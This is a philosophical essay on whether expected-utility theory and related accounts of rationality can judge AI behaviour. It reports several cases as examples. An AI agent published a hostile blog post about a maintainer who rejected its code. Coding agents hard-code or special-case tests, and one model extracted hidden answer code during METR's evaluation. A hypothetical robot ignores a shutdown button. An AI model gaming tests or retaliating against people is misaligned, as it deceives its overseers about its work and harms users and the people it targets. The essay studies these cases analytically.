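# Expected-utility rationality as a standard for judging AI behaviour

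## What expected-utility rationality requires

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it multiplies the value of each possible result of an act by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the highest sum. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with people in mind. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, to predict how advanced systems will behave and to test existing ones. The old disagreement about how much it means to call a choice rational in this sense applies to this work too.

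An example involving anger illustrates the disagreement. An insulted man pays $50 to make the person who insulted him lose $100. He expects no money back, no apology, and no later meeting where a reputation for retaliating might help him.

An AI agent did something comparable in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a small code change from "MJ Rathbun", a program built on language models that worked on open-source software with little supervision. The agent replied with a link to a post it had written about Shambaugh (Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent had gone through his past contributions and argued that he had rejected the code out of ego and fear of competition; it later posted an apology. Nobody outside knows for certain how much of this the agent did alone.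 Its anonymous operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the post. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

Expected-utility theory places requirements on patterns of preference, never on one act taken alone. Someone who knows a little decision theory might call both acts rational because the man preferred seeing his insulter punished to having $50, the agent preferred attacking Shambaugh to moving on, and both chose what they preferred. Someone else might find this ridiculous, since lashing out is what people usually mean by losing one's reason. The two may not disagree, because calling an act "rational" can make several different claims, only some of which expected-utility theory supports.

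### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference is ultimately a comparison between outcomes. A ≿ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B that it finds A strictly better, and A ~ B that it finds them equally good. An outcome is whatever one takes the agent to care about, described before anyone judges its choices. For the insulted man, it has to include whether the insult was answered as well as the money. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and pA + (1 − p)B stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

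A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome. If a lottery L yields the outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

Utility is different from money, so someone who takes a sure £100 over a 20% chance of £1000 may be maximising expected utility, even though the gamble pays £200 on average. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which £0, £100 and £1000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 1 for the sure £100.

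The definition of a preference is contested. Many economists treat it as a disposition to choose, which an observer can infer from behaviour (a "revealed preference"). Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, treat it as a judgement that explains the choice. The economists' definition is convenient for anyone testing an AI system, because they can see its choices but have to guess at the rest. But it loses information. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that picking A over B looks the same whether the agent prefers A or is indifferent and chose at random, and that a person who takes an apple over a banana because he believes the banana is made of wax has not shown that he likes apples better.

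### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) derived utilities from four conditions on preferences. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used the same conditions to test language models in *Sparks of Rationality*. A, B and C stand for any outcomes or lotteries.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A. An agent violates this if it has no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach sixty, not even the view that the two are equally good.
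- Transitivity: comparisons carry over. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. A man named Maurice, in an example by the philosopher John Broome, appears to violate this: he picks Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying home would be cowardly.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle. If A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. A person violates this if he would like an extra $10 but refuses every gamble for it that carries any chance of death, however small.
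- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. For every C and every p greater than 0, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. Someone violates this who prefers tea to coffee but would rather have a half chance of coffee than a half chance of tea, with nothing otherwise in both cases.

Expected-utility theory also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries counts as equal to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Some authors list this assumption as a fifth axiom.

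The axioms do not all have the same standing. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires Completeness, since an agent may have formed no judgement between two options. If preferences are defined by choices, however, Completeness holds automatically, because the agent must pick something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers doubts about Continuity by observing that people who say they would never risk death for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Transitivity has a more practical defence, the money pump, in which an agent with intransitive preferences accepts a series of individually attractive trades and ends up with a sure loss.

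Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais put forward in the early 1950s. The first choice is between $2400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2500, a 66% chance of $2400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain $2400. The second choice is between a 34% chance of $2400 and a 33% chance of $2500, with nothing otherwise, and here many of the same people go for the $2500. No utility function fits both answers. The first requires

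0.34·u($2400) > 0.33·u($2500) + 0.01·u($0),

after one subtracts the shared 66% chance of $2400 from each side. The second requires the same inequality with the sign reversed, once one subtracts the shared 66% chance of nothing. People who choose this way often stand by both answers after someone has explained the conflict, and so the example counts for some as evidence against the axiom and for others as evidence against the people.

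### What the theorem proves

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them. An agent's preferences over those lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Results of this form are called representation theorems. They show that preferences satisfying the four axioms are enough to guarantee that a utility function exists. This is much less obvious than the converse, that a maximiser of expected utility has consistent preferences. Andrews (2026) builds on this result in *Revealed Rationality*, proposing that language models be evaluated by checking whether they satisfy the axioms, without having to say in advance what a model should want.

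The insulted man can show how the construction works. Give him three possible outcomes. In Apology, the best, the insulter says sorry and the man keeps his money. In Punishment he is $50 poorer and the insulter $100 poorer. In Nothing, the worst, he keeps his money and the insult stands. Set u(Apology) = 1 and u(Nothing) = 0. Now offer him Punishment for sure against a lottery between Apology and Nothing, and vary the chance of an apology until he finds the two offers equally good. Say that this happens when the chance is 3/4. Then

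u(Punishment) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

We can use that number to predict his choices in new cases. Suppose he can either file a complaint, which has a 50% chance of Punishment and a 50% chance of Nothing and costs him the $50 only if it succeeds, or send a mutual friend to mediate, with a 40% chance of Apology and a 60% chance of Nothing. The complaint has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the mediator 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so he should send the mediator.

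The prediction follows from the axioms. He finds Punishment as good as a 3/4 chance of Apology, so Independence allows that lottery to replace Punishment. The complaint's 50% chance of Punishment is then equivalent to a 37.5% chance of Apology and otherwise Nothing, which is worse than a 40% chance of Apology. If he files the complaint anyway, he has violated an axiom, unless his preferences have changed since they were measured or the three outcomes omit something he cares about (he may dislike owing his friend a favour).

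The choice of 0 and 1 as the ends of the scale was arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, Punishment would have come out at 4 and the two plans at 2.5 and 2.6, which keeps their order. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Such changes of scale preserve ratios of differences. The difference between Nothing and Punishment is three times the difference between Punishment and Apology on both scales (0.75 to 0.25 on the first, 3 to 1 on the second). But "punishment is worth three quarters of an apology" is true only on the first scale and is therefore meaningless. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

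The order of the outcomes alone would not be enough to choose between the complaint and the mediator. If Punishment scored 0.9, the three outcomes would keep the same order, but the complaint's expected utility would rise to 0.45, above the mediator's. Because each agent's zero and unit are arbitrary, the theory also gives no way to compare how much the punishment pleased the man with how much it hurt the insulter.

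### Utility as a summary of preferences

The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, not that the man consults one or that anything in his head or in a language model's network stores the numbers. This is the "as if" reading of utility, and claims about future AI often take this form. For example, Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out an argument that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most cognitive work) will behave as if maximising expected utility.

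If utilities only summarise preferences, then "he paid because Punishment had the higher utility" explains nothing, since Punishment has the higher utility because he would pay. To treat utility as a measure of how strongly an agent desires something, one must also assume that the function constructed from the agent's preferences is the agent's true utility function. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this assumption explicit, and it does not follow from the theorem.

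The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun published the file that set its personality, a page of plain English that contains lines such as "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down" but no utilities. A utility function could still describe the agent's behaviour if its preferences across a wide range of choices satisfied the axioms. Its one hostile blog post is no evidence either way, because some utility function will fit any single act. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats critics' observation that the same is true of any behaviour at all.

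### Choices without known probabilities

The example supplied a probability, the mediator's 40%. Outside casinos and laboratories, agents rarely know the probabilities, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies only where they do. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where they don't, following an approach that Frank Ramsey had sketched in 1926. In Savage's version, an act is a function from states of the world, which the agent cannot control, to outcomes. Preferences between acts then reveal beliefs as well as desires. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. Likewise, suppose the insulted man finds Punishment exactly as good as an act that brings Apology if his insulter has a conscience and Nothing if not. He is then treating it as 75% probable that the insulter has a conscience.

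Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if it ranked each act f by the sum of u(f(s))·P(s) over the states s, where P is a unique probability function and u is a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. His axioms require more than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, including preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. Some of these assignments are acts that nobody could perform, such as one that guarantees a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Some of the conditions are included because the proof needs them, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that they cannot seriously count as requirements of rationality.

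### Three claims in one word

A person who calls the $50 revenge rational could mean that the man's choices are consistent with one another, that paying was a suitable means to what the man wanted, or that revenge on a stranger is a sensible thing to want. The objector who thinks of rage as the opposite of reason is usually denying the last claim, which expected-utility theory does not address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which values are appropriate. Andrews writes that an AI model that passes every test has some well-defined beliefs and some well-defined utility function, and "both could be terrible".

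The axioms define consistency. It is less clear whether they also require an agent to choose means that suit its ends. Representation theorems seem to merge the two requirements, since an agent with consistent preferences always prefers whatever best serves the utility function that those preferences determine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a puzzle, because there are many ways to be consistent and surely not all of them serve the agent's real ends. A man who wants above all to be on good terms with his brother, but consistently picks remarks that will start a fight, may satisfy all four axioms. His choices maximise some utility function, but not one that reflects what he wants. Criticising him requires evidence about his ends besides his choices, such as what he says or what he later regrets. The LessWrong post *Contra this post from the Sequences* judges emotions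 by means and ends alone, arguing that anger or sadness can be rational only to the extent that it helps a person get what he wants.

We can't judge whether the AI agent chose its means well until we specify its goal. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh took the agent's post as an attempt to shame him into accepting its code. If that was the goal, the post was a poor choice, because Matplotlib's general policy required a human in the loop for new code contributions, and a blog post could not change that. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth merging from anyone, but the agent could hardly have counted on that, and the standard judges a choice by the probabilities at the time. If the goal was to damage Shambaugh's reputation, the post did better, since about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

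## Choosing what "rational" will mean and whose goals count

Whether MJ Rathbun chose its means well depends on the goal one assigns to it and on what one means by "rational". Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no agreed definition. AI researchers have mostly borrowed their definitions from economics, philosophy and psychology, which also disagree with one another. Economists look for maximised utility and consistent preferences, and philosophers look for justified beliefs and sound reasoning. Psychologists still argue over whether people who break the rules of logic and probability are irrational or are reasoning well with limited time and knowledge.

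We can compare the main definitions of "rational" by applying each to the same act. A shop owner asks a coding agent for a function that calculates the sales tax on any order, and supplies twenty sample orders, with the correct tax for each, as tests. The agent writes a function that looks up those twenty orders in a table and returns zero for any other order, which programmers call special-casing the tests. The function passes all twenty tests, but the shop then charges its real customers no tax.

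Real coding agents can pass the tests they are shown without meeting the full specification. In the benchmark *SpecBench* (2026), an agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, and researchers then run held-out tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent reached the ceiling on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests were lower. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents hard-coded test cases on 22% to 44% of ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some answers that the problem statement allows, and on about 2% or fewer of the others.

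### Any ends, or only money

Expected-utility theory judges an agent's choices by the agent's own goals, whatever they are. An observer has to infer those goals, and can't do so from one lookup table. Suppose the agent's other choices show that it values only passing the tests. Say that the lookup table is certain to pass, while an honest attempt has a 60% chance of producing a function that works and passes, and a 40% chance of producing one that does neither. With a utility of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the lookup table has an expected utility of 1 and the honest attempt 0.6, so special-casing is rational. If the agent instead values working software, the lookup table has an expected utility of 0 and the honest attempt 0.6, so special-casing is a mistake.

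Economists disagree about what they are inferring. Blume and Easley's *Rationality* (2007) distinguishes a consistency view, which is the "as if" reading of utility, from an intentional view, on which beliefs and desires are real mental states that lead to action. Economists often profess the consistency view but use the intentional one in practice, because explaining a market requires motives. On the consistency view, the coding agent's choices need only fit together. On the intentional view, the agent must in some sense want the tests to pass, which is a much larger claim about a language model. Blume and Easley also deny that rationality requires expected utility, which they regard as one small class of models for choice under uncertainty.

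A narrower definition equates rationality with self-interest, usually in money. The man who paid $50 for revenge was irrational by that definition, whatever he wanted. Economic models often leave out concern for others, but Blume and Easley call this "a matter of style, rather than an axiom of rationality". The term *homo economicus* adds to the confusion. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes two computer scientists who describe AI researchers as trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, but he uses the term for anyone who strictly follows expected-utility theory, greedy or not.

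A coding agent has no money of its own, so the money definition can't be applied to it without choosing whose money to count. A human contractor whose client pays when the tests pass would profit from special-casing them unless the client was likely to notice. The company that sells the agent might gain customers from high test scores and lose them later over broken tax software, but the shop owner loses money either way.

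### A performance measure set from outside

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines rationality without referring to what the agent wants. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, an agent is rational if, for any sequence of observations, it selects the action that it can expect to maximise a performance measure, given those observations and its built-in knowledge. The measure scores what happens in the environment. It cannot be the agent's own opinion of how it did, because an agent could then achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself.

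The designer chooses the measure and can choose a bad one. In the textbook's example, a rational vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects will clean the floor, dump the dirt back on it and clean it again. Giving it a point for each clean square at each moment works better. Special-casing is like dumping the dirt because it maximises the measure while defeating the measure's purpose. Russell and Norvig treat this as a fault in the measure, and advise designers to reward the result they want in the environment rather than the behaviour they think will produce it.

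In Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the utility function lies outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. The lookup table is therefore rational if the measure is tests passed and irrational if the measure is orders taxed correctly. Because rationality in this sense depends on expected success, an agent can be rational despite bad luck or honest ignorance. An agent that misread an unclear tax rule and wrote a wrong function might still be rational by the shop owner's measure. That excuse doesn't apply to the agent with the lookup table, because the request covered any order.

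Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find a mismatch of this kind in language models generally. Developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word), but evaluators grade it on whether its answers are correct and its reasoning coherent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use the term "GenAI Evaluation Paradox" for the result that a model can predict tokens well and still look irrational to evaluators.

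Their description fits current coding agents less well. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers now train these agents mostly on rewards for passing hidden tests, so the mismatch is now between passing the tests and writing software that works. An agent that special-cases may be doing almost exactly what its training rewarded. But passing tests may not be its goal, because training can instil habits that earned rewards without instilling a desire for the rewards, much as evolution favoured having children without making people want as many as possible.

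### Limited time and computing power

Taken literally, all of these definitions demand too much, because working out the best action takes time and the chance to act may pass first. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

The economist Herbert Simon based his alternative, bounded rationality, on how people make decisions in practice. They set an aspiration level, search until they find an option that reaches it, and stop, which Simon called satisficing. The coding agent can stop at the lookup table if its aspiration level is "all the tests pass", but it has to keep searching if the level is "safe to use on real orders". Someone must set that level, and Simon's definition does not specify who.

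*Coding or Cheating?* found that on hard problems frontier models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. That could be satisficing, with the agent accepting the first option that is good enough, but an agent that maximised its test score would behave the same way. Russell and Subramanian grant that satisficing helps to describe real decision-makers, but they object that Simon's work gave designers no general method for building good ones.

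Their own proposal, bounded optimality, moves the standard from actions to programs. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected success of a program l when it runs on a machine M in a set of environments **E**, measured by the designer's utility function. The bounded-optimal program is

l\* = the program, among all those that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, **E**).

Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that the definition is attractive because it never requires the impossible. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must do best.

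Suppose the coding agent has thirty minutes. The lookup table would take one minute to write, a function that handles half of all orders would take twenty, and one that handles nearly all of them would take sixty. The half-working function is the agent's best option if the measure is the share of real orders taxed correctly, but the lookup table is still best if the measure is tests passed. The shortage of time excuses the agent for mishandling half the orders, but it doesn't excuse special-casing the tests unless passing them was the goal.

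Bounded optimality can also count against a habit that helps in a single case. Suppose clients accept any program that passes the tests they run, and in a fraction h of jobs they also run held-out tests. An agent that always special-cases the visible tests succeeds in 1 − h of jobs. An agent that always works honestly succeeds in 60% of jobs whatever h is, because a function that works also passes the held-out tests. If the measure is jobs accepted, special-casing is the better policy when clients run held-out tests on fewer than 40% of jobs, and honest work is better when they run them on more.

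### Responding to reasons

Many people would call the lookup table unreasonable without first asking what it maximised. Besold and Uckelman, in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), defend a concept of rationality closer to that reaction. They argue that if maximising utility is the standard of correct behaviour, nobody can act rationally but unethically. This objection has little force against expected-utility theory, which sets no standard for an agent's ends. Their stronger objection is that consistent preferences are only a small part of what people mean when they call someone rational, and that an adequate concept of rationality must stay connected to reasons. They cite the philosopher Andy Clark's phrase "reason-governed behaviour".

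To apply this to the coding agent, we have to know why it wrote the table. The shop owner's request was a reason to write a general function. The tests were meant to show that the function worked, and special-casing them made them useless as evidence. Whether an agent that understood both points and ignored them failed to respond to reasons depends on what counts as a reason. If all of an agent's reasons come from its own desires, an agent that cared only about passing tests had no reason to care about the shop's taxes, and the verdict is the same as under expected utility. But if a request is a reason in itself, the agent was irrational whatever it wanted. We can't decide between these views by looking at the agent's code, which may not even show which facts it took into account.

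### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup.

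METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gave about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 because doing so left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

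METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had a right to review the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The model's behaviour was the same under all three scoring rules, so the more than twentyfold difference came from the definition of success. Anyone who calls a model successful therefore has to say by which rule. The figures do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is rational, because METR did not test whether its preferences were consistent, and a high rate of cheating fits several explanations. The model may have been maximising its score, repeating tricks that training had rewarded, or misunderstanding which strategies the task allowed. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect the rate of cheating.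 Even by METR's own measure, one could not call the exploits poor choices without knowing whether the model had reason to expect them to count as failures.

### "It is only a definition"

A researcher who writes "in this paper, *rational* means *satisfies the four axioms*" is stipulating a definition, which no one can refute. The problem comes if the researcher then concludes that a rational system must be sensible or safe, because those conclusions rely on the ordinary meaning of the word. Blume and Easley make a similar complaint about "rational expectations", the economists' name for the hypothesis that people's beliefs are correct. People can act in their best interest as they see it and still be mistaken, but the name makes anyone who doubts the hypothesis seem to be defending irrationality.

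Most definitions of rationality are explications rather than mere stipulations. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) for an exact concept meant to replace a vague one. He wanted an explication to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and, where possible, simple. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, their concept of fish became less similar to the old one, but they could say much more about the animals it covered.

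An explication can fail to capture the concept it is meant to clarify. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking, the gaming of a test at the expense of its purpose, by the gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests. This can't be faulted if it only stipulates how the paper uses the term. But as an account of gaming, it is open to the objection that an honest but less able programmer, whose features work separately but break when combined, would show a gap too. *SpecBench* found larger gaps in smaller models, as we would expect if this objection is right.

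Three tests are useful for a definition of "rational": whether it predicts behaviour, whether it gives advice, and whether it rules anything out.

Consistency alone predicts very little. Blume and Easley point out that someone's consistent choices from every set of options observed so far imply nothing about their choice from a new set. We could predict the insulted man's choice between the complaint and the mediator only by also assuming that his preferences would stay the same. Similarly, a coding agent that maximises its test score should stop special-casing once it learns that the shop will run enough held-out tests, whereas an agent that special-cases out of habit may carry on. We cannot tell from the rates in *EvilGenie* which kind of agent we have, because even a score-maximising agent would rarely need to hard-code answers to unambiguous problems that it could solve honestly. Bounded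 optimality predicts behaviour only if training has found the best program, or something close to it.

Whether a definition of rationality is useful as advice depends partly on who is using it. Under the axioms, an agent with inconsistent preferences should change one of them, but the axioms don't determine which one. Bounded optimality is useful to designers because they choose the program, and the textbook definition gives them a reason to be careful about the performance measure. By the money definition, the insulted man should keep his $50, but he can reasonably ignore that advice if money is not what he cares about. Even good advice is little help in predicting what agents will do. As Blume and Easley note, the money pump is a reason to avoid intransitive preferences, not evidence that anyone avoids them.

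Whether expected-utility theory rules anything out depends on how we describe the outcomes. If they are fixed as sums of money, the theory rules out the common pattern of answers to Allais's two choices, but it rules out nothing if we can redescribe them after seeing the behaviour. Blume and Easley give the example of a hungry but polite dinner guest. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece of the main course, he takes the medium one, but if only the small and medium pieces were left, he would take the small one. No fixed ranking of the pieces allows both choices, yet few people would call him irrational. We can make his choices consistent by counting "took the biggest piece on the plate" as part of the outcome, but similar additions would make almost anyone's choices consistent.

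## Describing the outcomes, and when every act counts as rational

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues against the inference that a coherent AI system must be goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about certain states of the world across varied circumstances. He shows that adding detail to the outcomes can make any possible agent's choices consistent.

### A utility function for any behaviour

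The construction starts from a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's next action after any history (the full sequence of situations and actions so far). Take any policy π that never acts at random, and define utility over complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π takes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π produces a history worth 1 whatever happens around it, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can score higher, so π maximises expected utility. A policy that departs from π with probability q scores 1 − q. If π is the policy of the coding agent that wrote the lookup table, then writing the table is the best possible choice under U. If the agent had written a working tax function instead, a utility function built the same way would have made that the best possible choice.

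The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows this. An agent that ranks lotteries over histories by the expected value of U satisfies all four axioms, because the axioms don't restrict which utilities are assigned to which outcomes.

A similar function awards one point for each action that matches the policy, but following the policy doesn't always maximise it. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off when someone presses a button, and someone presses it on the third step of a run that could last 100 steps. Obeying earns three points. Ignoring the button loses the third point but leaves 97 more steps on which the robot can match its policy, for a total of 99. Scoring the history as a whole avoids the problem, because a single wrong action reduces the score to 0.

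Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had used a construction of this kind for a more hopeful purpose, to show that a reward function for good behaviour must exist. They let H be the set of histories in which an AI system avoids a list of known safety problems, and rewarded the system every few steps if and only if its history belonged to H. As long as H isn't empty, an optimal agent stays within it. They add that developers may not be able to learn this reward function from a reasonable amount of data.

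A policy that acts at random needs separate treatment because it has no single action to match. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at each of ten steps to decide whether to twitch left or right. We could give utility 1 to every history made up of actions the robot might take. The robot then scores 1, but so does a robot that always twitches left, so the function doesn't account for the coin. Or we could wait until the robot has finished and give utility 1 only to the sequence that occurred. But that sequence had a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the coin-tossing policy had an expected utility of about 0.001, compared with 1 for a robot built to perform exactly that sequence. The expected utility of a random policy is an average over the fixed policies it mixes, so it can't exceed that of the best one. Tossing coins can therefore tie for best, but it can't be the only best policy unless the outcomes include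 the tossing itself.

Having a utility function in this sense is different from wanting something. Shah's example is a robot that merely twitches. A robot trying to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to protect its battery, but the one that merely twitches would keep twitching as its battery ran down.

### Splitting one outcome into two

We can do the same with preferences. Broome's traveller Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home, and no assignment of utilities to these three outcomes fits that cycle. But Maurice may object that there are four outcomes, because staying home instead of going to Rome is restful, while staying home instead of going to the mountains is cowardly. If we give the restful stay a utility of 3, Rome 2, the mountains 1, and the cowardly stay 0, all three of his choices maximise utility and his preferences no longer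 form a cycle.

This commits Maurice to ranking staying home after turning down Rome above staying home after turning down the mountains. He can never reveal that preference by choosing, because no one can offer him both at once. The philosopher James Dreier suggests asking him instead. Maurice's preferences are rational if he cares which alternative he turned down to stay home, and irrational if he just hadn't noticed the cycle. The question has to be open-ended, because another traveller might have the same cycle for a different reason. Perhaps she enjoys Rome except when she could have stayed home, in which case Rome is the outcome to split.

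The polite dinner guest, an example that goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, takes the medium piece when offered three pieces but not when offered only the two smaller ones. This violates a condition more basic than Transitivity, which is that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, call this the contraction property.

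One repair is to describe each outcome by what both people get, such as "the medium piece for him and the small or large one for the other guest". Another is to describe the pieces by rank, as largest, next-to-largest and so on. Either way, he is no longer choosing once from a larger set and once from a smaller set contained in it. The contraction property then holds only "vacuously", as Baccelli and Mongin put it, because it no longer applies to his choices.

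Sen's second example needs no such repair. A woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She has learned something about him from the longer menu. Suppose that tea with a safe host is worth 1, staying home 0.5 and tea with a dangerous host −1. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that he is dangerous, tea has an expected utility of 0.9 and she should go. If the offer of cocaine raises her estimate to 50%, tea has an expected utility of 0 and she should stay home. She ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases and changes only her beliefs about him.

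### Cyanide and the charge of emptiness

*Words Worth Noting* (2022) reproduces a passage in which the economist Robert Frank attacks the "present aim standard", which judges people by whatever aims they happen to have. Frank objects that a person who drank cyanide because he felt a compelling desire to do so would count as rational under this standard, and that one could excuse almost any other behaviour by saying the person preferred it.

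Part of this objection is about ends, for which expected-utility theory sets no standard. The more damaging part is that if our only evidence that the man wanted cyanide is that he drank it, we could have explained anything else he did in the same way. With other evidence, we could find that the explanation is false, for example because he mistook the glass for almond liqueur.

Some utility theorists reply that the theory isn't empty, because unconscious, self-destructive desires often stop people from maximising utility. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, argues that this reply fails. If the man who keeps provoking his brother unconsciously wants to hurt him, the fights are a good means to that end, and he is still maximising something. Piper concludes that the principle that people maximise utility is "either vacuous or inconsistent" if it is meant to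 hold of everyone by logical necessity.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

One remedy is to specify the outcomes before looking at the choices. Economists usually do this by letting utility depend only on material goods, but then the common answers to Allais's two choices conflict with expected-utility theory again.

The restriction also makes some sensible people count as irrational. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother can give a treat to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben, or toss a coin for it. She prefers tossing the coin to giving the treat directly to either child. If the outcomes are only "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utility function fits her preferences, because the coin toss's expected utility is halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes. Her preference makes sense because she cares about fairness, so *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts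 "Abbie gets it by a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Abbie gets it because her mother chose her".

Allais's choices can be treated the same way. Someone who turns down a sure $2400 and wins nothing may feel much worse than someone who wins nothing in a gamble he was likely to lose. Say that $2400 has a utility of 1, $2500 has 1.04, and winning nothing has 0, or −1 if the person turned down the sure $2400. The first gamble then has an expected utility of 0.33 × 1.04 + 0.66 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.9932, which is less than the utility of the sure $2400. In the second choice, the 33% chance of $2500 has an expected utility of 0.3432 and the 34% chance of $2400 has 0.34, so both of the popular answers maximise expected utility.

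Feelings can't fully explain these choices, because a dying man might give the same two answers about money that will go to his children after his death. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that he dislikes taking avoidable risks, and that the outcome should include having taken one. But the more we include such facts in the outcomes, the less we can use von Neumann's method of measuring utilities. To measure the mother's utilities, we would have to offer her a lottery between two outcomes that are reached without chance, which is impossible.

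Baccelli and Mongin also object that people who redescribe outcomes usually stop as soon as the counterexample is gone. They propose a harder test, developing the new description into a full theory with decision theorists' existing tools. For Allais's choices, they used existing theories of regret and disappointment and found that the resulting theory could keep the threatened axiom or reproduce the popular answers, but not both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the expected-utility rule and put the constraints on the utility function, though he grants that Baccelli and Mongin may be right that this is impractical for regret.

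Even if we leave the outcomes open in principle, we can still have good evidence about them in a particular case. I think this is the most useful point for someone testing an AI system. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of players at the world chess championship, who want to win and know where the pieces are. If one of them leaves his queen to be taken for nothing, we don't conclude that he secretly wanted to lose it.

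### Letting only states of the world count

Shah's function depends on the agent's actions, so another remedy is to let utility depend only on the state of the world. In a money pump, an agent pays for a series of swaps and ends up where it started. The agent has wasted its money if its utility depends only on what it holds at the end, but an agent whose utility depends on histories may value going through the swaps.

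The restriction alone rules out no policy, because a utility function that gives every state the same number makes every policy optimal. It has content only if we also assume that the agent prefers some states to others. For example, suppose a robot switches between the kitchen and the hall at every step, and its utility depends only on where it ends up. For its last move to be optimal from either room, each room must be at least as good as the other. The robot must therefore be indifferent between the rooms, so staying put would have been just as good.

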